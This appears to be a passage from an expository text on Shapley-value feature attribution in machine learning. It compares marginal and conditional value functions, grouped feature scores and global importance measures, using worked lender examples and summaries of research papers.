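Frye and colleagues also showed how a developer could hide a model's dependence on sex. If the other features together reveal a person's sex, the developer can replace the sex input with a formula that uses those features. The predictions stay the same, but the marginal score for sex falls to zero. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when only the sex input changed. The new model made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people and was equally accurate. Averaged over the population,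 its marginal score for sex was zero, while its conditional scores were similar to the original's.

Someone who favours marginal values can reply that zero is correct, since the new model ignores the sex input. An auditor who wants to know whether the predictions still follow sex is asking a different question. Conditional scores help answer it but do not settle it, because sex will also get a nonzero conditional score in a model that uses only income if men and women in the data have different incomes, just as x₂ did above. Chen and colleagues agree that conditional values can help detect such bias, and add that other methods, such as checking correlations directly, can also find stand-ins for a sensitive feature.

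### Estimating the conditional version

Marginal values are easy to compute because they only require combining cases and running the model. Conditional values require the distribution of the missing features for every possible set of known ones. Only applicant 1 in the lender's table has both an income of £30,000 and a loan of £20,000, so if the eight applicants were a sample from a larger population, the estimate for that pair would be based on a single case. With 28 features, there are about 268 million sets of known features, most of which will have no exact match in any realistic dataset.

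Aas and colleagues propose four ways around this:

- Treat all features as jointly normal, which gives a formula for the missing ones.
- Keep each feature's own distribution and use the normal formula only for the dependence between them (a Gaussian copula).
- Average over real cases, with more weight on those whose known features are close to the case in question.
- Combine methods, using weighted real cases when at most three features are known and one of the normal formulas otherwise.

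The third method gives a case at distance D the weight exp(−D² ÷ 2σ²). A small σ makes the estimate noisy because only the closest cases count, while a large σ includes cases that match poorly. As σ grows without limit, all cases get the same weight and the method reduces to KernelSHAP. In practice, the user's choice of σ therefore puts the result somewhere between the conditional and marginal versions.

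In a simulation with ten skewed features and a model made of decision trees, the average errors relative to the true conditional Shapley values were as follows.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Jointly normal | 0.377 |
| Weighted real cases | 0.307 |
| Weighted real cases and normal formula combined | 0.199 |

The differences can also be large in practice. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicted mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. KernelSHAP and the combined method mostly agreed on features that were almost independent of the rest, but gave very different scores to some strongly correlated ones. For one customer, one method found that a set of related features raised the predicted risk more than any other set, while the other method found that the same set lowered it the most.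 The true conditional values for these customers are unknown, so the evidence for the combined method comes from the simulations.

TreeSHAP's result in the table may be surprising, because its developers intended it to account for some of the dependence. The version tested here, called "path-dependent", follows both branches when it reaches a split on a missing feature and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. Frye and colleagues likewise found that its scores roughly track the marginal scores. Their explanation is that trees tend to split on the most predictive features first, and the method favours those features but is otherwise a marginal calculation.

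Frye and colleagues prefer to learn the conditional version with neural networks. One of their methods trains a network to generate realistic values for the missing features. The other trains a surrogate model to predict the original model's output when some inputs are hidden. The prediction that minimises squared error is the conditional expectation, so training the surrogate to minimise that error moves it toward the right value function.

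They compared the two methods on survey data about drug use. The data had only ten yes-or-no features, so they could also compute the conditional version directly. The lowest achievable squared error was 0.0436. The surrogate reached 0.0441, the generating network 0.0536 and the marginal version 0.0634. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many runs of the original model as the generating network. But it works for only one model, while the generating network can serve any model that uses the same data.

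With any of these methods, the explanation depends on a second model, which may be wrong. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, studies this problem for scores averaged over a population. If the assumed type of dependence is wrong, the confidence intervals centre on the wrong value, and more data does not correct this. Gnasso proves an upper bound on this error that shrinks to zero as the assumed dependence approaches the true one.

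A compromise called manifold-restricted Shapley values keeps the marginal procedure but discards unrealistic combinations. In the lender's example, dropping the two combinations that match no real applicant leaves six scores that average 58.3, between the marginal 60 and the conditional 57.5. Someone still has to decide which combinations are realistic. When two features are always equal, only the combinations where they match remain, so a feature the model doesn't use again gets a nonzero attribution.

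### Choosing between them

Kumar and colleagues (2020) drew the more radical conclusion that having two approaches is an irreconcilable problem for Shapley values as a way of scoring features. Chen and colleagues answer that each approach suits a different purpose. Marginal values suit explanations that are meant to be "true to the model", and conditional values suit those meant to be "true to the data".

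Their example of the first purpose is a bank customer who has been refused a loan. They trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking. This was guaranteed because the model is linear in the log odds of default, the quantity they measured, so a feature's marginal score is exactly the change that setting it to its average would undo. The experiment illustrates well what marginal scores mean, but it does not test them on a model whose result was not known in advance.

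For the second purpose, they used gene activity in patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that gives most features a coefficient of zero and tends to pick only a few from each correlated group. If the Lasso picks the wrong gene from a group, the right one gets a marginal score of zero. Conditional scores spread the credit over the whole group, and ranking the genes by these scores recovered more of the 40.

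However, the researchers got a similar result much faster by replacing the Lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features, and using marginal scores. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional scores had taken six hours on a laptop. So even someone who is interested in the data does not always need conditional scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors would be better still, since marginal and conditional scores agree when features are independent.

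Frye and colleagues also checked what "true to the data" means. To predict from the drug survey whether people had taken LSD, they trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 possible sets of the ten features. They then used the Shapley formula to divide the gain in accuracy among the features. The result agreed with the conditional scores of a single model that used all ten. Conditional scores for a good model therefore show how much information each feature carries about the outcome, whether or not the model relies on that feature.

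In September 2026 Gnasso still described the choice as unsettled. He uses the conditional version but thinks the two versions measure different quantities and that neither is better in general. That seems right, and it means a score is incomplete without the name of its value function.

Many users never make this choice because they accept their software's default. According to Gnasso, recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal version by default and offer the path-dependent one as an alternative. KernelSHAP in the shap package also uses the marginal version. The shapr package, which builds on the work of Aas and colleagues, offers a wide range of conditional estimators. Both packages' results are called Shapley values, but for the model f = 2·x₁ at (1, 1), the marginal values from shap would be (2, 0) and the conditional values from shapr would be close to (1.2, 0.8).

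### Looking for regions where explanations agree

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the choice by dividing the data into regions where it makes little difference. Their algorithm builds a decision tree. At each step it tries many ways of splitting the cases in two, recomputes two chosen explanations within each part, and keeps the split that most reduces the gap between the explanations. The two explanations may differ in their value function or in how they count interactions.

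One of their examples contains the terms x₃ + 2·x₄, where x₃ is either −1 or 1, and x₄ varies around x₃ with a standard deviation of 1. If we know only x₄, its marginal effect is 2·x₄. Its conditional effect is larger in size because x₄ also helps predict x₃. At x₄ = 1, the expected value of x₃ is about 0.76, so the marginal effect is 2 and the conditional effect is about 2.76. If we split the cases by x₃, its value is fixed within each region, so the two effects agree.

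The researchers also applied GRANITE to hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. Over the whole dataset, the marginal and conditional curves for temperature and humidity were far apart at very low and very high values. One split cut the disagreement to about 37% of its original size, and three levels of splits, which give at most eight regions, cut it to between 11% and 16%, depending on the model. Disagreement due to interactions fell further, to 3% or 4%. These figures are for pure and full effects. Herbinger and colleagues expect Shapley values to come closer together when the gap between pure and full effects shrinks, but they did not include Shapley values in the comparison of marginal and conditional curves.

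The researchers say the method works best when effects change abruptly. Smooth relationships may need so many regions that the explanation becomes hard to read. For the two jointly normal features above, for example, splitting the cases at x₁ = 0 lowers the correlation within each half only from 0.8 to about 0.63. The algorithm's memory use grows with the square of the number of cases, so the researchers used samples of 1,000.

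Splitting the data also means that each explanation compares a case with the average of its own region. If the lender split its applicants by loan amount, applicant 1 would be 12.5 points below the average for people with £20,000 loans, instead of 20 points below the average for everyone. The loan amount would contribute nothing to that difference, because everyone in the region has the same loan amount. If an applicant was refused partly because of the size of the loan, the scores would no longer show this, and the applicant would have to learn it from the definition of the region.

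## Scoring features in groups

Another way to handle correlated features is to group those that belong together and give each group one score. An applicant may learn more from one score for "debt" than from separate scores for loan amount and monthly repayment. However, different methods of computing a group's score can give different results for the same prediction.

### Removing, summing and merging

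Joint removal treats all the features in a group G as missing at once and measures how far the output falls:

v(all features) − v(all features outside G)

A second option is to add up the Shapley values of the group's members. A third is to treat each group as a single player in the Shapley calculation, as Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, propose. They divide the features into g groups that do not overlap, and the score of group G is

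φ_G = Σ [ |T|! · (g − |T| − 1)! ÷ g! ] · [ v(T ∪ G) − v(T) ]

This is the usual Shapley formula, except that T is now a collection of other groups and |T| is the number of groups in it. The scores still satisfy efficiency, which scores from joint removal generally do not. Merging features also saves computation. With 50 single features, the formula for each score has about 560 trillion terms, but with five groups it has 16.

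The Owen value divides each of these group scores among the group's members, again by Shapley's rule. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes it as a Shapley value that uses only the orders in which members of the same group appear consecutively. If every group has one member, the Owen value equals the ordinary Shapley value, as *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) points out.

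Joint Shapley values score sets of features without requiring a fixed division into groups. The method adds features in sets instead of one at a time, and a set's score is the average amount it contributes when added. *Joint Shapley values* (2021) applies the method to film reviews, for example to compare the word "disappointed" with the pair "won't" and "disappointed". The number of possible sets doubles with every extra feature, so scoring them all soon becomes impractical.

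### Three small models

All these methods give applicant 1's debt group a score of −10 relative to the average applicant, because the lender's formula only adds and subtracts. For the following three less simple cases, the columns on the right show the scores for x₁ and x₂ together.

| Case | x₁ and x₂ removed singly | Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ | Removed jointly | Summed | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
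| max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ − x₂ at (2, 1.9) | 2 and −1.9 | 2 and −1.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| three identical features | 0 and 0 | 1/3 and 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The first model outputs the larger of two values, and the baseline is (0, 0). When both features are 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so single removal gives each a score of 0. Removing both lowers the output to 0, so their score as a group is 1. Their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which is negative because they duplicate each other. The two numbers differ because a group attribution includes everything the group contributes, while an interaction leaves out what each member contributes on its own.

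In the second model, also with a baseline of (0, 0), the features are nearly equal and have opposite effects. Each gets a large score, but the pair moves the output by only 0.1. The individual scores would be small under the conditional value function, because each feature's value largely determines the other's. If the features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99, their conditional Shapley values are about 0.07 and 0.03.

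In the third case, three features always have the same value, and we use the conditional value function. The model's output is 1 above its average. Learning any one of the features tells us this, and learning the others adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3 and two of them sum to 2/3. If we merge those two into a group, the group and the third feature are equally informative players, so each gets 1/2. Removing the pair together gives it a score of 0, because the third feature still provides all the information. The Owen values are 1/4 for each feature in the pair and 1/2 for the third.

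### When the sum equals the group's score

Jullum and colleagues prove that summing and merging give the same result if two conditions hold:

- The model is additive between groups, meaning that it is a sum of parts that each use the features of only one group.
- The groups are independent of one another. Features within a group may still be correlated.

Under these conditions, a group's score is the value of its own part of the model minus that part's average value. The other groups don't affect this score, so it doesn't matter when the group is added. The theorem is about the conditional value function. For the marginal value function, the first condition is enough, because that function already ignores correlations between known and missing features.

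The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) show what causes a difference in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*. They study scores for a model's accuracy, but the same algebra applies to a single prediction. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the features involved, while merging features into groups splits it equally among the groups involved.

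For the function x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the output of 1 is an interaction of all three features, and each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3. If x₁ and x₂ form a group, their values sum to 2/3, but the group gets 1/2 when it is scored as a single player alongside x₃. The remainder, defined as the group's score minus the sum, is −1/6. An interaction between just two features in different groups leaves no remainder, because each feature gets half of it whether the features are scored individually or in their groups.

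The three identical features have the same remainder for the same reason. Even if the model uses only one of them, the conditional value function has an interaction of size 1 among all three.

Au and colleagues suggest using the remainder to measure how much higher-order interaction between groups a model has learned. A large remainder is informative, but a remainder of zero does not rule out such interactions. If an interaction involves four features, two from each of two groups, both methods give each group half of it, so it leaves no remainder. Remainders from different interactions can also cancel out.

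Jullum and colleagues simulated what happens when their conditions fail. They used ten jointly normal features with the same correlation between every pair, set to 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. They divided the features into three groups of four, four and two, or into five pairs. For 100 cases, they computed the average absolute difference between the summed and merged scores, using the conditional value function.

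For a linear model, the gap was close to zero without correlation and grew as the correlation rose. Adding products of features from different groups did not widen it, as we would expect for interactions of only two features. The gap tended to be larger with three groups than with five. In another test, the correlation within groups was fixed at 0.87 and only the correlation between groups varied. The gap stayed small as long as the correlation between groups was low, despite the strong correlation within them.

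The researchers also tested a model that adds up cosines of the features, along with terms of the form a·b + a·b² + a²·b for pairs of features from different groups. The gap was large even when all the features were independent. This is puzzling because each of these terms involves only two features, so in theory the gap should be zero. Sampling error may explain part of it, since the researchers estimated each conditional value from 1,000 random draws. The result is therefore weak evidence that nonlinearity by itself makes the two methods disagree.

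### Recording the same information differently

Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summing the Shapley values of a group's features. The sums take longer to compute and, under the conditional value function, do not in general equal the groups' proper Shapley values. An advantage of sums is that regrouping the other features doesn't change them, while it can change the score of a group merged into a single feature.

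In *Why Groups Matter*, Chen and colleagues give the best argument for merging features. Their example is a model of default risk with three features: the number of payments less than three months late, the number more than three months late, and income. A customer has the values 0, 40 and 20, and the baseline is zero for each feature. Either income or the number of payments more than three months late is enough on its own to raise the predicted risk from almost 0 to almost 1, so those two features get 1/2 each and the other gets 0. The scores of the two late-payment features therefore sum to 1/2.

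Suppose the lender records the total number of late payments instead of the number less than three months late. The customer's values become 40, 40 and 20. Each feature is now sufficient by itself, so each scores 1/3, and the two late-payment scores sum to 2/3. The customer, the information and the prediction have not changed. The merged score of the late-payment group is 1/2 in both versions.

The sum of a group's Shapley values can also fall when the risk rises. In another model, a customer has three shorter and three longer payment delays, and the Shapley values of the late-payment features sum to 1.25. If the three shorter delays become longer ones, the customer is a greater risk, but the sum falls to 1.00. The merged score is about 1.00 in both cases. In a model trained on public credit data, the sum for late payments also fell when one of a customer's payments went from being 30 days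 late to 60 days late, while the merged score did not.

These examples were chosen to show that the problem can occur, so they can't be used to estimate how often it does. They are still a good reason to merge features when the choice of how to record them is arbitrary, as it often is with counts and ratios. Another common case for merging is a category such as "type of job", which software often turns into a separate yes-or-no feature for each job. Jullum and colleagues suggest merging these back into one group, since people don't need a separate score for each job a person doesn't have.

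### Choosing the groups

The simplest approach is to group features by meaning. For a model of house prices, Jullum and colleagues suggest groups such as the building, luxury amenities, location, surroundings and past sales. In an example about fraud, *Dimensions of Power* (2026) groups features that belong to the same "evidence channel". Such groups are easy to name but may be strongly correlated with one another.

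A clustering algorithm can group strongly correlated features. This keeps most of the correlation inside the groups, where it does not cause summed and merged scores to differ. However, the resulting groups may be hard to describe, such as a cluster that contains income, postcode and phone model.

*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) groups features that interact in the model. Its algorithm checks whether adding one set of features changes the output by the same amount with and without another set. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the algorithm repeatedly halves the second set to find the features responsible, and puts them in the same group as the first set. No interactions above the threshold should remain between the final groups, so removing a group, summing its features' scores and merging its features into one all give essentially the same score.

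For the model x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, all three Shapley values are 1. Sivill and Flach consider this misleading because setting x₂ or x₃ to zero lowers the output by 2, while setting x₁ to zero lowers it by 1. Their method gives 1 to x₁ and 2 to the group of x₂ and x₃. With the conditional value function, it also groups correlated features. An exact copy of a feature then joins the original's group and leaves the other scores unchanged, which solves a problem from the previous section.

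The method has clear limits. For x₁·x₂·x₃, it puts every feature in one group, whose score is just the whole difference from the baseline. With the conditional value function, the grouping varied a lot with the threshold, and it is hard to say how correlated two features should be before they are joined. The features in credit data, which have many weak correlations, could easily end up in one large group.

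In tests on three artificial functions, Shapley Sets had no error, while ordinary Shapley values had average errors of 0.34, 1.14 and 0.54. But the researchers defined the correct score for each feature as the value of its whole interacting group, so Shapley values for single features could hardly have matched it. They also removed the top-ranked item and measured how far the prediction moved toward the average. Shapley Sets generally did better than KernelSHAP, but its top item could contain several features, which the researchers acknowledge may make the comparison less reliable.

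Some natural groups overlap, such as biological pathways that share genes. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, sum the genes' scores within each pathway and then scale the sums down to correct for genes counted more than once. A residual covers genes that belong to no pathway. For models of Alzheimer's disease and breast cancer, several of the highest-scoring pathways matched earlier medical findings. This is encouraging, but both diseases have so many published findings that some matches would be likely anyway.

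The choice of groups can greatly change the score of a feature outside them. If ten features are identical, each gets 1/10 of their combined score under the conditional value function. Merging nine of them raises the tenth feature's share to 1/2. A company could therefore make a sensitive feature look unimportant by leaving all of that feature's proxies ungrouped. Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard for grouping and that it may help to explain the same prediction with several groupings.

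### What a group score hides

Merging features into a group can hide effects that cancel out. Applicant 4 has an above-average loan amount, which contributes −5, and a below-average repayment, which contributes +5, so the debt group's score is 0. Lowering the loan amount in the input to £10,000 would still raise the applicant's score from 65 to 75, although the applicant might conclude from the group's 0 that debt does not matter.

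A group score also does not show which of the group's features was responsible. Jullum and colleagues trained a random forest on 10,302 car insurance records to predict whether a customer had made a claim. They sorted the features into personal information, track record and car information. For a single mother with four children, personal information raised the predicted risk the most. The researchers find this unsurprising because she drives 27 miles to work and two of her children drive. Those may be the reasons, but the group also contains her gender, income, job and marital status. The score does not show which of these features the model relied on, so the group is too broad to be useful for checking discrimination.

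Larger groups can also score higher just because they contain more features. Some researchers therefore divide a group's score by its size, but this can mislead. Au and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended equally on three features. Two belonged to a group of six and one to a group of two. The larger group scored about twice as high, as it should. Dividing by size would rank the smaller group first, because half of its features matter, compared with a third of the larger group's.

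Their other simulations show that a group's score depends on how the model learned from it. Three groups of ten features affected the outcome through the same formula. When the correlations within each group were about equally strong, the groups got equal scores. Weakening the correlations within two of the groups lowered those groups' scores. In a random forest, methods that shuffle a group's values scored the least correlated group, on average, less than half as important as the most correlated one. The trees' first splits had mostly used features from the most correlated group. The scores may have described the forest correctly, but they didn't show that all three groups affected the outcome in the same way.

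### Group importance in additive models

A generalized additive model is a sum of curves, each of which depends on one feature. Some versions also include terms for pairs of features. Since the contribution of each curve is visible, a feature's importance is usually its average absolute contribution over the training data. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, extend this to groups:

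importance of G = average of | sum of the contributions of the features in G |

Adding the contributions before taking absolute values allows them to cancel, while the reverse order would just give the sum of the single importances. For the lender's eight applicants, income, loan amount and monthly repayment each have an importance of 5. The debt group, made up of loan amount and monthly repayment, contributes −10 for three applicants, +10 for three and 0 for two, so its importance is 60 ÷ 8 = 7.5. Debt therefore matters more than income across the population, although the three features are equally important individually.

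Groups can overlap, and anyone can define them after training, because computing their importance requires no retraining. The formula includes only the single-feature curves, so it leaves out any pair terms in the model.

Bosschieter and colleagues tested the measure on three artificial datasets of a million cases each, using a type of additive model called an explainable boosting machine. Each dataset had two features:

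- When the second feature was a copy of the first, the model divided the signal evenly between them. The group's importance was about twice that of either feature.
- When the features were independent and the outcome depended on which was larger, their effects were opposite. The group was slightly more important than either feature but far less important than their sum.
- When the features had opposite effects and were highly correlated, the group was less important than either feature.

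The third result matches the model x₁ − x₂ above. As the correlation approached 1, the group's importance fell toward zero, even though the two features together still completely determined the outcome in these data. A low group importance means that the group's total contribution is usually small, not that the group is unnecessary to the model.

The researchers then predicted a depressive symptom using data from 1,396 visits by 521 adolescents. The features were 23 measurements of brain networks, which formed one group, and 131 others in eight groups. Emotional stability was the most important single feature, but five of the nine groups were more important. The top group was life events and trauma, even though only five of its features were among the 20 most important. Many of its features are highly correlated, so each gets only a small part of the signal they share.

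Two methods based on shuffling also ranked the life events and trauma group and the personality traits group as the top two. The three methods disagreed more about tests of memory and reasoning, which came third with the new measure and fifth and seventh with the others. Bosschieter and colleagues prefer their own result because it fits the literature on depression. A model trained on only their top three groups was almost as accurate as one trained on all nine, although the other six had importance scores well above zero. High importance scores for several correlated groups therefore do not mean that a model needs all of them.

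Their second study examined deaths within 90 days of 105,336 hip replacements in Pennsylvania. A group of neighbourhood features, such as median income, education and the share of people living alone, was about eight times as important as race and more important than age and sex combined. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the neighbourhood group contains at least eight features, while the others contain one or two. Race is also probably correlated with some neighbourhood features, and if so, part of their shared signal counts toward the neighbourhood group.

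### BlockCIR

BlockCIR, which Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, propose for groups of correlated features, needs only a table of inputs and the model's outputs for them. For a single feature, the method is called ExCIR. It measures how far the feature and the output lie from their typical values in each case, multiplies the two distances, and computes

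score = ½ · ( 1 + sum of the products ÷ sum of their absolute values )

The typical value is the midpoint between the lower and upper quartiles. A score of 1 means that the feature and the output are always on the same side of their typical values, 0 means that they are always on opposite sides, and ½ is neutral. In the lender's table, income scores 1 and the two debt features score 0. The zeros mean only that larger debts go with lower outputs, not that debt is unimportant.

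For a group, BlockCIR adds up the products of all its members in both sums, so the group's score is a weighted average of its members' scores. Copies of a feature therefore do not raise the score, which avoids double counting. But a group cannot score higher than its highest-scoring member, so the method cannot detect a signal that exists only in the combination. If the output is x₁ − x₂ and the two features are equally variable, the pair scores about ½, although it determines the output completely. The weights also depend on units. If the loan amount is in thousands of pounds and the repayment is in pounds, the repayment has 20 times as much weight in the lender's debt group.

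Sengupta and colleagues tested ExCIR on 29 datasets. It was fast, taking 0.17 seconds in one comparison where SHAP took 25 seconds, and it often reproduced its full ranking from 20% to 40% of the rows. There is much less evidence for the group version. On simulated data with blocks of correlated genes, the top features under group scoring largely matched those under single scoring, which shows that the two versions are consistent but not that either is right.

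ExCIR's single-feature rankings were also less useful for prediction than those of six other methods. With only the eight top-ranked features, average accuracy was 0.62 for ExCIR and between 0.73 and 0.77 for the others. The researchers report that the method fails on some nonlinear relationships and that confounding distorts its rankings. They recommend using it alongside a score that is more faithful to the model.

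## Ranking features across a population and across retrained models

Developers and auditors often want to know which features a model relies on in general, not only for one prediction, so they compute a global score for each feature and rank the features by it. Four such scores are common, and they can disagree even about a model as simple as the lender's.

### Four global scores

The mean absolute Shapley value is the average size of a feature's Shapley values over many cases, ignoring their signs. It measures the feature's effect on the model's output without using the true outcomes, so a feature can score highly while making the predictions worse.

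Permutation importance measures how much a model's error rises when one feature's values are shuffled among cases with known outcomes. Both measurements use the same model. Shuffling breaks the link between the feature and the outcome, but it also produces off-manifold inputs when features are correlated.

Another way to measure a feature's effect on accuracy is to retrain the model without it and see how much the error rises. This is called drop-column importance or LOCO ("leave one covariate out"). It avoids unrealistic inputs but requires training a new model for every feature.

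SAGE, which Covert and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies the Shapley formula to accuracy. A feature's score is the average reduction in error from adding it to the known features, taken over all possible orders. SAGE fills in the missing features without retraining the model, so the user again has to choose between the marginal and conditional versions. Gnasso measures error against the model's own prediction from all the features instead of the true outcome, so his scores reflect each feature's effect on the output rather than on accuracy.

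Suppose the lender's formula predicts some outcome exactly for the eight applicants, so its error, the average squared difference between score and outcome, is 0. When features are missing, the last two rows below use predictions from a linear formula fitted to the remaining features.

| Global score | Income | Loan amount | Monthly repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute Shapley value (marginal) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
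| Permutation importance, average over all shuffles | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Refitting without the feature | 50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| SAGE | 50 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

Income ties with the other features in the first row but leads in the rest, because squaring the errors gives more weight to the few applicants whose incomes are far from average. The loan amount scores low under refitting because the repayment partly makes up for its absence. Under SAGE, the loan amount reduces the error by 56.25 if it comes before the repayment and by 18.75 if it comes after, for an average of 37.5.

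### What a score of zero means

People often drop the features at the bottom of a ranking, so it matters what an importance score of zero means. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant. It may be unrelated to the outcome, add no information about the outcome beyond the other features, never change the model's output, or have no causal effect. They then ask which of these a zero from each method establishes.

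A score of zero is clearest when it comes from refitting, where it means that the same kind of model can do just as well without the feature. The feature may still contain useful information that other features duplicate. If loan amount and repayment were exact copies, each would score zero, and a developer who dropped both for that reason would remove all of the model's information about debt.

The result also depends on the kind of model. In one of Raskutti and colleagues' examples, the outcome and a second feature, x₂, both equal x₁². A linear model cannot square x₁, so it has to use x₂, while a more flexible model could do without it. The measure of error matters too. With squared error, a feature that makes outcomes more variable without changing their average would score zero.

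The null player axiom gives a Shapley value of zero to any feature that never changes v, but a feature that does change v can also get zero. One example is f = x₁ − 2·x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros. Adding x₁ first raises the output by 1, and adding it second lowers the output by 1, so its Shapley value is 0. A feature's mean absolute Shapley value across cases is zero only if its Shapley value is zero in every case, which is much less likely.

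SAGE can give a positive score to a feature that is safe to drop. Suppose x₁ influences x₂, x₂ influences x₃, and x₃ influences the outcome, with random noise at each step. Once we know x₃, x₁ adds nothing, so refitting the model without x₁ gives it a score of zero. But x₁ helps when x₂ and x₃ are missing, so its average contribution, which SAGE reports, is positive. MinShap, a recent variant that Raskutti and colleagues describe, uses the smallest contribution instead of the average, so it gives x₁ zero.

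A permutation score of zero means only that shuffling the feature did not make this model less accurate. The feature may still predict the outcome well if the model uses a copy of it instead.

### Two meanings of "feature impact"

Some software and papers rank features by "impact", but they mean different things by it. In DataRobot's machine learning platform, feature impact is a score calculated for a model. Users can choose between permutation importance and the mean absolute Shapley value, according to the documentation, *Feature Impact*. The software computes permutation importance by default for the model it recommends. Two charts with the same title can therefore show effects on accuracy if they use permutation importance, or effects on the model's output if they use Shapley values.

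Both versions use a sample of the training data, by default 2,500 rows for permutation and 5,000 for Shapley values. This can inflate the scores of useless features. If a model has fitted chance patterns in applicants' star signs, shuffling the star signs will make it less accurate on its training records, although the feature would not help with new applicants. The software also rescales the scores so that the top feature gets 100%. The chart therefore shows the features' relative effects on accuracy or on the output, and even a model that predicts almost nothing has a feature at 100%.

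DataRobot separately reports an "importance" for each feature, which measures how strongly the feature by itself correlates with the outcome. This can miss features that predict the outcome only in combination. If the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, each coin alone is uncorrelated with the outcome, even though the two together determine it.

In *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance*, Parr, Wilson and Hamrick (2020) use "impact" for a feature's isolated effect on the real outcome and "importance" for its usefulness to a model. They argue that people routinely confuse the two and have probably made bad business and medical decisions as a result. To illustrate the difference, they applied SHAP to four models of Boston house prices. Three of the models fitted the data well, but a random forest and a boosted model ranked the same two features first and second,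 while a support vector machine reversed them. A feature's effect on real prices cannot depend on the choice of model, so the two rankings cannot both reflect impact.

Parr and colleagues therefore define impact in terms of the true function that produces the outcome. A feature's impact is the average distance the outcome has moved, across the feature's values, when only that feature is raised from its lowest value. For y = x₁² + x₂ + 100, with both features between 0 and 3, the movements are x₁² and x₂. The areas under these curves are 9 and 4.5, so x₁ has two thirds of the total impact and x₂ one third. Importance uses the same curves but gives more weight to common values. For example, a bulldozer's price may keep falling as it gets very old, but this matters little to a model's accuracy if most bulldozers in the data are fairly new.

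One weakness of the definition is that the result depends on where the curve starts. If x₁ were the year of manufacture and someone recorded the same machines' ages instead, the curve would start from the other end. Its area would be 18 instead of 9, and the feature's share of the total impact would rise from two thirds to four fifths.

On real data, their software estimates the curves without a fitted model. The true impacts are unknown, so the researchers tested how well models predict using only the top-ranked features. Good results show that these features are useful for prediction, but they don't show that the estimated impacts are correct. Interpreting the estimates as real-world effects also requires causal assumptions.

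### Averages that hide opposite effects

A global score can hide that a feature helps some people and harms others. For example, a model might score loan applicants using only the length of the loan and whether the applicant has a steady job. Half of the applicants have a steady job, and half of each group chooses a long loan. Everyone starts with 65 points. A long loan adds 5 points for people with steady jobs and subtracts 5 for everyone else, and a short loan does the opposite.

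Switching from a short loan to a long one raises the score by 10 points for half of the applicants and lowers it by 10 for the other half, so the average effect is zero. The Shapley value of loan length is 2.5 or −2.5 for each applicant, because the whole deviation from 65 comes from an interaction between loan length and having a steady job, which the two features share equally. These values also average zero, but their mean absolute value is 2.5. That mean shows that loan length affects the score, but not that a longer loan would lower the score for half of the applicants. Plotting the signed values against loan length, separately for applicants with and without steady jobs, would show this.

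### Why similar features swap ranks

Rankings can also change when a developer retrains a model, even if the model's predictions hardly change. As we saw earlier, the models f = x₁ and g = x₂ can give the same outputs for all real cases but opposite marginal rankings, and a small random difference in training may decide which one we get. Conditional scores do not fully solve this unless the features are exact copies. If the features are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the conditional scores at (1, 1) are (0.505, 0.495) for f and (0.495, 0.505) for g, so the order still flips.

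Gradient boosting can amplify such accidents because it builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Suppose loan amount and monthly repayment are almost perfectly correlated. Each tree typically sees only a random part of the data, and that sample can determine which feature gives a slightly better first split. If the model splits on loan amount first, that split explains most of what the repayment could have explained, so later trees gain less from splitting on the repayment. With another random seed, the model may split on the repayment first.

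When two features are correlated, the Lasso tends to keep one and drop the other. A random forest trains each tree independently, so chance differences in which feature a tree picks roughly even out across the forest. DataRobot states that trees spread impact on accuracy or output uniformly over correlated features. This describes random forests fairly well, but not always boosted trees.

### A theorem about unstable rankings

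Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking of such features cannot have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: it places one feature above another whenever that feature has the higher score in the model.
- Stable: it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- Total: it decides the order of every pair, without ties. (They call this "complete", which here has nothing to do with efficiency.)

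Their premise, which they call the Rashomon property, is that for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and some other model scores the second higher. The proof is short. A total ranking has to put one feature above the other, say the loan amount above the repayment. If the ranking is stable, it does so for every model. But at least one model scores the repayment higher, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

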